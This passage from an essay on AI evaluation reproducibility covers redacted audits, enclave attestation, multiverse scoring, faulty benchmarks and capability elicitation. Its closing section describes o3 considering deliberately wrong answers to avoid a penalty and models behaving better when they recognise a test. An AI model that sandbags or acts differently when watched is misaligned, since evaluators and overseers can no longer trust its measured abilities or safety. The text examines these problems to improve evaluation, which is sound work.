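The public often can't see the evidence behind such judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

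A committee of the British House of Commons then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 to supply the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Some redactions matter less. In early 2026 METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

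Redaction does the most harm when an evaluator makes a broad judgment, because readers need the evidence to decide whether they agree. It would matter much less if the evaluator certified only specific facts. METR or Transluce could rebuild a company's safety report from the internal logs and publish a two-sentence result, for example that every number matched and that 60 randomly chosen records contained no grading errors. This would reveal almost nothing a competitor could use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

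Readers would also want to know who pays the certifier. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. Public institutions already fund cascad, which shows that this better arrangement can work, though on a much smaller scale.

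### Proving a score without showing the test

Computer scientists have proposed replacing some of this trust with technology. Suppose an evaluator has a secret test and a developer has secret weights, and neither will hand theirs over. They could use a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read:

1. The two sides agree on a program that contains the harness and the grader.
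2. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the enclave, and the evaluator loads the encrypted tasks.
3. The hardware records a checksum of the program, and the program computes checksums of the weights and the tasks.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score and the checksums.
5. The hardware signs this output with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

Anyone can check the signature. The signed statement, called an attestation, is in effect a claim that running this program on this model and these tasks gave 60.0%. It resembles a cascad certificate, except that the reader trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of a reviewer.

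*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The extra computing time can be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that the secure mode of Nvidia's chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and hardly slowed large models. Leading closed models run on many chips at once, so the system also has to protect the connections between chips.

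Enclaves are weakest against someone who can physically open the machine. In the *TEE.fail* attack (2025), researchers attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys and used them to forge attestations. A developer that runs the test in its own data center has this kind of access, so a neutral party should probably house the machine.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a checksum and prevents the developer from swapping in different weights later. It then runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced the answers. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the weights.

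Generating these proofs takes far more computing than generating the answers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving 500 short answers would take more than five days. Proving a full agent benchmark on a much larger model would be far harder.

If the developer is willing to give one auditor the weights, it is simpler for the auditor to regenerate a random sample of the answers in a deterministic mode.

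An attestation or proof covers only the computation. If the grader wrongly rejects answers in bold type, the signed score will be too low. If the model memorized 150 of the tasks in training, the signed score will be 72%. The developer could also publish only the best of several attestations, unless the enclave numbers every run or the two sides fix the number of runs and the random seeds in advance.

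The attested model may also differ from the one that customers use. Users of a closed service would need a fresh attestation with each answer to know that the weights matched, and the service's hidden instructions and filters would need checksums too. To test an agent, the evaluator would also have to put its tools and the computer it works on inside the sealed system, or the result would depend on something the attestation doesn't describe.

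## Whether a reproduced number supports the claim

Premise 6 of the argument for transfer is that reproducing a number supports the claim made from it. Even if an outsider builds the report, re-scores the log, queries the model again and gets 60.0% every time, that number may still be poor evidence that the model is good at science or safe to release. Researchers were debating this problem long before anyone evaluated language models.

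### The case against exact re-runs

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argued against the growing demand that machine learning researchers share all the code behind their experiments. Drummond calls an exact re-run "replicability", roughly the reverse of the National Academies' usage, and considers it the weakest check. Drummond argues that "one should replicate the result not the experiment", because agreement between two experiments is more valuable the more they differ.

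Drummond's example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He concluded that light takes time to travel, but many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Most scientists accepted the idea only after 1729, when Bradley found evidence for it in the apparent movements of stars. Timing Io's eclipses again in the same way would have given the same numbers without ruling out the other explanations.

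Drummond thought that exact re-runs would do little except expose fraud, which was too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible research can still be wrong*, argue that an analysis can run perfectly on public data and still mislead because of a bad study design, missing data or a factor the researchers left out. They argue that re-running the code helps reviewers find a bad analysis sooner, but preventing one takes better training and methods that hold up when ordinary analysts use them.

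### Why re-running is still the minimum

A re-run can expose errors as well as fraud. Herndon, Ash and Pollin re-examined an influential economics study by Reinhart and Rogoff, which had found that growth drops once public debt passes a threshold. They found that a spreadsheet mistake had left out a few countries. More seriously, the threshold came from an unusual way of weighting the data, and a more standard weighting gave a smoother relationship. Peng (2015) argues that they could find these errors because the analysis was reproducible.

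Peng makes the same argument about the Duke cancer studies, where it is less convincing. *Five selfish reasons to work reproducibly* points out that any co-author could have spotted the swapped labels on an ordinary laptop, but nobody did because the data and analysis were not transparent.

Drummond's preferred check also works better when the original materials are available. A conflicting result from a different experiment shows that something is wrong, but not where. Angermeir and colleagues faced this problem with the GPT-4 translation test because they did not have the original answers.

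Rasmussen, Whitley and Welty (2023), in *Pragmatic reproducible research*, describe recomputing the results as a minimum standard when repeating a study isn't feasible, as with a clinical trial or a long study of the same patients. Repeating an evaluation of a retired model isn't feasible either. Recomputing the score meets the minimum standard, but it doesn't establish that the score means what the evaluator thinks it means.

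### An evaluation that failed its own audit

Dipankar Sarkar's self-audit, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, shows how much a checker can learn by doing more than re-rendering a report. Sarkar had asked eight open-model variants from five families to list the rules and conditions in each prompt several times, then ranked the models by how consistent their lists were.

The score for two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items across both. Two lists of ten items with eight in common contain 12 different items, so they score 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. Sarkar stored 293 outputs and later examined seven claims and assumptions, of which only one remained strongly supported.

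| Claim or assumption | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Rank the models again on resampled prompts | Supported: it came last in 99% of resamples |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent model | Rank the models again on resampled prompts | Not supported: it kept first place in only 68% |
| The way of merging repeated measurements doesn't matter | Apply another reasonable rule | Four of the eight rows changed |
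| Results settle after a certain number of runs | Read the tolerance setting in two ways | 80 of 98 cases settled early under one reading, 50 under the other |
| DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models are inaccessible | Inspect the software that called them | Withdrawn |
| A consistent list is a correct one | Compare the lists with the marked rules | Not supported |
| Someone else can rerun the study | Call every model again | False: four of the eight were gone within ten weeks |

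Sarkar tested the ranking thousands of times, each time drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again. Only the bottom of the table was stable. The second-worst model kept its place 86% of the time, but the four in the middle kept theirs only 27% to 48% of the time. The nominal winner's first place depended on just three prompts.

The merging rule mattered because Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once, in rounds with different budgets. Of the 127 combinations of prompt and model, 35 give the same items every time if the larger-budget round takes priority, but only 26 do if the earliest round does. The study's headline figure is therefore either 27.6% or 20.5%, depending on the rule, even though the models' answers are the same. Both rules are reasonable, but Sarkar had not recorded which one the analysis used.

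An early version of the study called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models "structurally inaccessible". Sarkar's software timed out after 60 seconds and logged anything slower as a connection failure. In later tests of 11 other models, one needed 77.7 seconds to produce a valid answer. The timeout had probably made slow models look unreachable, but Sarkar could not confirm this because the original DeepSeek model was no longer available. Anyone who repeated the study with the same software would have reproduced the mistake.

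Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral's largest model was slightly more consistent than its smallest (0.80 against 0.77), but 83% of the rules it listed as copied from the prompt were actually there, compared with 91% for the smallest model.

Sarkar found these failures using existing data, plus requests that showed which models were no longer available and how slowly current ones respond. This is one small study of an unusual task, so it can't show how common such failures are. But the checks need few resources, and most evaluators who keep their outputs could run them.

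### Computing the result under every reasonable choice

Comparing two merging rules is a small multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) recommends listing the reasonable options for each data-processing step, computing the result for every combination of options, and reporting all the results.

A reanalysis examined a study that had linked women's religiosity to fertility and relationship status. The original researchers had made five debatable choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one person counts as single. The reasonable options for these choices gave 120 versions of the dataset, and only 7 produced a statistically significant result. The published analysis was one of the 7, so re-rendering it would have given the same p-value of 0.012 every time.

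A multiverse analysis can also show what to fix. In the follow-up study, many of the differences came from a survey question that put "dating" and "involved with only one partner" in the same answer. With a clearer question, researchers would not have had to choose how to classify the people who gave that answer.

An executable report can do this with an evaluation's stored answers. The author writes the scoring as a function with options, lists the options in a table and has the code run every combination. In the earlier 500-question example, the score was 308 out of 500 after the reader fixed the pattern that rejected bold letters. Suppose the other 192 records include these:

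- 10 requests that failed
- 7 answers that give the correct option in words but no letter
- 5 answers that name the correct letter and then a wrong one, of which the grader keeps the last

The author could count failed requests as wrong or leave them out, accept or reject answers written in words, and keep the first or last answer letter. These choices give eight scores.

| Letter kept | Answers in words | Failed requests count as wrong | Failed requests left out |
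|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Rejected | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| Last | Accepted | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| First | Rejected | 62.6% | 63.9% |
| First | Accepted | 64.0% | 65.3% |

All eight scores pass a 60% threshold, so the claim that the model passes it doesn't depend on these choices. A claim that the model reaches 63% holds for only five of the eight. The table leaves out the original rule that rejected bold letters because that rule was a mistake, not a reasonable alternative.

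A scoring rule can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) stored five open models' answers to multiple-choice questions about images and changed only the rule for answers without a clear letter. One benchmark, MMAD, includes questions about whether industrial parts are defective. When a model replied "The object is a nail", MMAD's scorer picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked it correct.

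Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under that rule and 44.4% when Hasan and Lwowski counted unclear answers as wrong. Three of the five models always answered with a clear letter, so their scores did not change. Using the first letter instead of the last changed one reasoning model's score by 9.5 points, and MMAD's own 13 harnesses do not all use the same one.

A multiverse analysis shows how much the score can vary but not which version is right. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the unclear answers without seeing the answer key. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet MMAD's rule marked 72% of them correct. Counting them all as wrong was also unfair, because 17% gave the correct answer in words.

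How to handle missing answers is another choice worth testing. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing 232 outputs. Rescoring only the scenarios that every model had completed changed the positions of seven models in the middle of the ranking, but not those at the top or bottom.

Steegen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective. An evaluator could leave out options that give embarrassing results, but a skeptical reader can add them to an executable report. *Increasing the Transparency of Research Papers with Explorable Multiverse Analyses* (2019) lets readers switch between options inside the paper. Running the analyses usually takes very little computation. The package for *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models also judge each other, recomputes every number from stored records in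 about a minute without calling any model.

### Choices that need new queries

Stored answers can't show how the model would have responded to a different prompt, so varying the prompt requires new calls to the model. Varying several other choices also requires new calls.

| Choice | What the checker has to call |
|---|---|
| Rules for unclear answers, failed requests and repeated attempts | Nothing |
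| Which model grades the answers, and its instructions | The grader |
| Prompt, scaffold, tools, temperature and token limit | The evaluated model |

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of grading instructions, keeping the answers fixed. The overall score stayed between 49.4 and 53.9 on a 0–100 scale, but repeating the default set-up changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, even at temperature 0. The overall result was much steadier than the individual verdicts, as it was with the graders of the research proposals.

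An evaluator who uses one prompt and one grader will also underestimate the uncertainty of the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the variation due to tasks, prompts and graders. Leaving out the ways these interact, the idea is:

*variance of the score = task variance ÷ number of tasks + prompt variance ÷ number of prompts + grader variance ÷ number of graders*

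The original score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points as an estimate for new tasks. Suppose that rewording the prompt typically moves the score by 2 points, and that changing the grader also moves it by 2. With one prompt and one grader, the full standard error is the square root of 2.2² + 2² + 2², or 3.6 points. Reporting 2.2 would understate it by about 40%.

More tasks would make the understatement worse. With 5,000 tasks, the reported error would fall to 0.7 points but the full error only to 2.9. Using three prompts and three graders on the original 500 tasks would reduce the full error to 2.7, slightly lower than with ten times as many tasks. Sarkar cites Messing's estimate that the usual standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, so an accurate interval would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

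A ranking can lose its support when the intervals include more sources of variation. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts made with six harnesses and found that the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs after adding the variation between tasks and harnesses. Someone who repeated the test with the original harness might get the same order again and wrongly conclude that it would hold with any harness.

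### A fault that reproduces perfectly

Repeated runs and a multiverse of scoring rules may not reveal errors in the benchmark itself. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses on TAU-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

TAU-bench deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules, recognize the problem and refuse. The grader checks the final state of the booking database, which for these tasks should match the original. An agent that does nothing therefore passes without knowing any of the rules.

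The 38% score would reproduce exactly. The agent uses no sampling, so every run gives the same answers, and re-scoring them gives the same grades. A secure enclave would also sign the result.

This fault also makes the scores of real agents hard to interpret. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on 50 airline tasks and GPT-5 scored 30%, below the agent that does nothing. Some of the low scores were probably due to the conversations that the grader never graded, which Liu later found. But even 54% is ambiguous. Suppose 19 of the 50 tasks, or 38%, require no change to the database, and two agents each pass 27 tasks:

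| Agent | Tasks that need no change (19) | Tasks that need a change (31) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 passed | 8 passed (26%) | 54% |
| B | 10 passed | 17 passed (55%) | 54% |

Agent B is about twice as good at changing bookings, although the totals are identical. An executable report with a row for each task could show the two kinds of task separately.

Faulty tasks on the same benchmark can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues looked at how often leading agents passed an airline task in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made this rate look nearly 50% too low. The two kinds of fault won't reliably cancel out, because they affect different tasks and different agents.

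The best check for the empty-response fault is to run an agent that does nothing. It doesn't need a model, so anyone with the harness can run it with almost no compute, even after the evaluated model is gone. Evaluators could include it in every report as a baseline. It would have exposed faults in other benchmarks too. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

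### Claims that a model can't do something

Safety reports often claim that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network, usually on the evidence of a low score. But a model can score low because it lacks the ability or because the test setup kept it from showing the ability. An exact re-run repeats the same setup, so reproducing the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

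Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of scores that were too low. Tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some tests, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Some evaluators count a refusal as a failure, although a model that refuses may be able to do the task. A low token limit can also cause a capable model to fail, as AISI found with its hacking tests.

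Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and considers it safe if it passes fewer than 20. It passes 5. The log shows how the other 95 attempts ended:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reached the token limit | 30 |
| Refused | 12 |
| Needed a tool that wasn't installed | 8 |
| Finished and got it wrong | 45 |

Fifty of the failures were unfinished attempts, which are weak evidence of inability. If the model could have passed all fifty tasks under better conditions, its score would have been 55%, so the log alone isn't enough to show that the true figure is below 20%. An executable report can compute this upper figure and show it beside the headline score, so readers can see how much the claim depends on unfinished attempts.

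A re-run under the same conditions would again give about 5%. A more informative check would repeat those 50 tasks with a higher token limit, the missing tools and a way around the refusals. If the model then passed 20 of them, its score would be 25% and the safety claim would be false. The 45 tasks it got wrong are better evidence for the claim, but the model might solve some of those too with a stronger scaffold.

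The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, an attacker who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming that the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker.

Drummond's argument is most persuasive here. If a second team uses a better scaffold and ten times the budget and the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it can't do the task than getting the same low score twice. But the second team has to test the same model, and outsiders may not be able to try every method. For example, they can't retrain a closed model to stop refusing unless its owner lets them. They can retrain an open-weight model and test it again years later with better tools.

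No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability, so the report should state the effort along with the result. For example, it could say that the model passed 5 of 100 tasks with one attempt each, 10 million tokens and a named scaffold. All these details are in the log, so code can insert them into the sentence.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which o3 considered answering physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. A low score obtained this way could look like a lack of ability.

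The same problem affects tests of good behavior. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when they look like tests and 80% when they seem to come from a real user. An evaluator whose prompts all look like tests will measure 99%, and so will anyone who sends the same prompts again. The log covers only those prompts, so no analysis of its scores can reveal the 80% rate.

A checker would need new prompts that are harder to distinguish from real use, or a sample of real conversations, which usually only the model's owner has. If the checker can read the model's reasoning, it may also show that the model suspected a test, but a model could recognize a test without writing that down.
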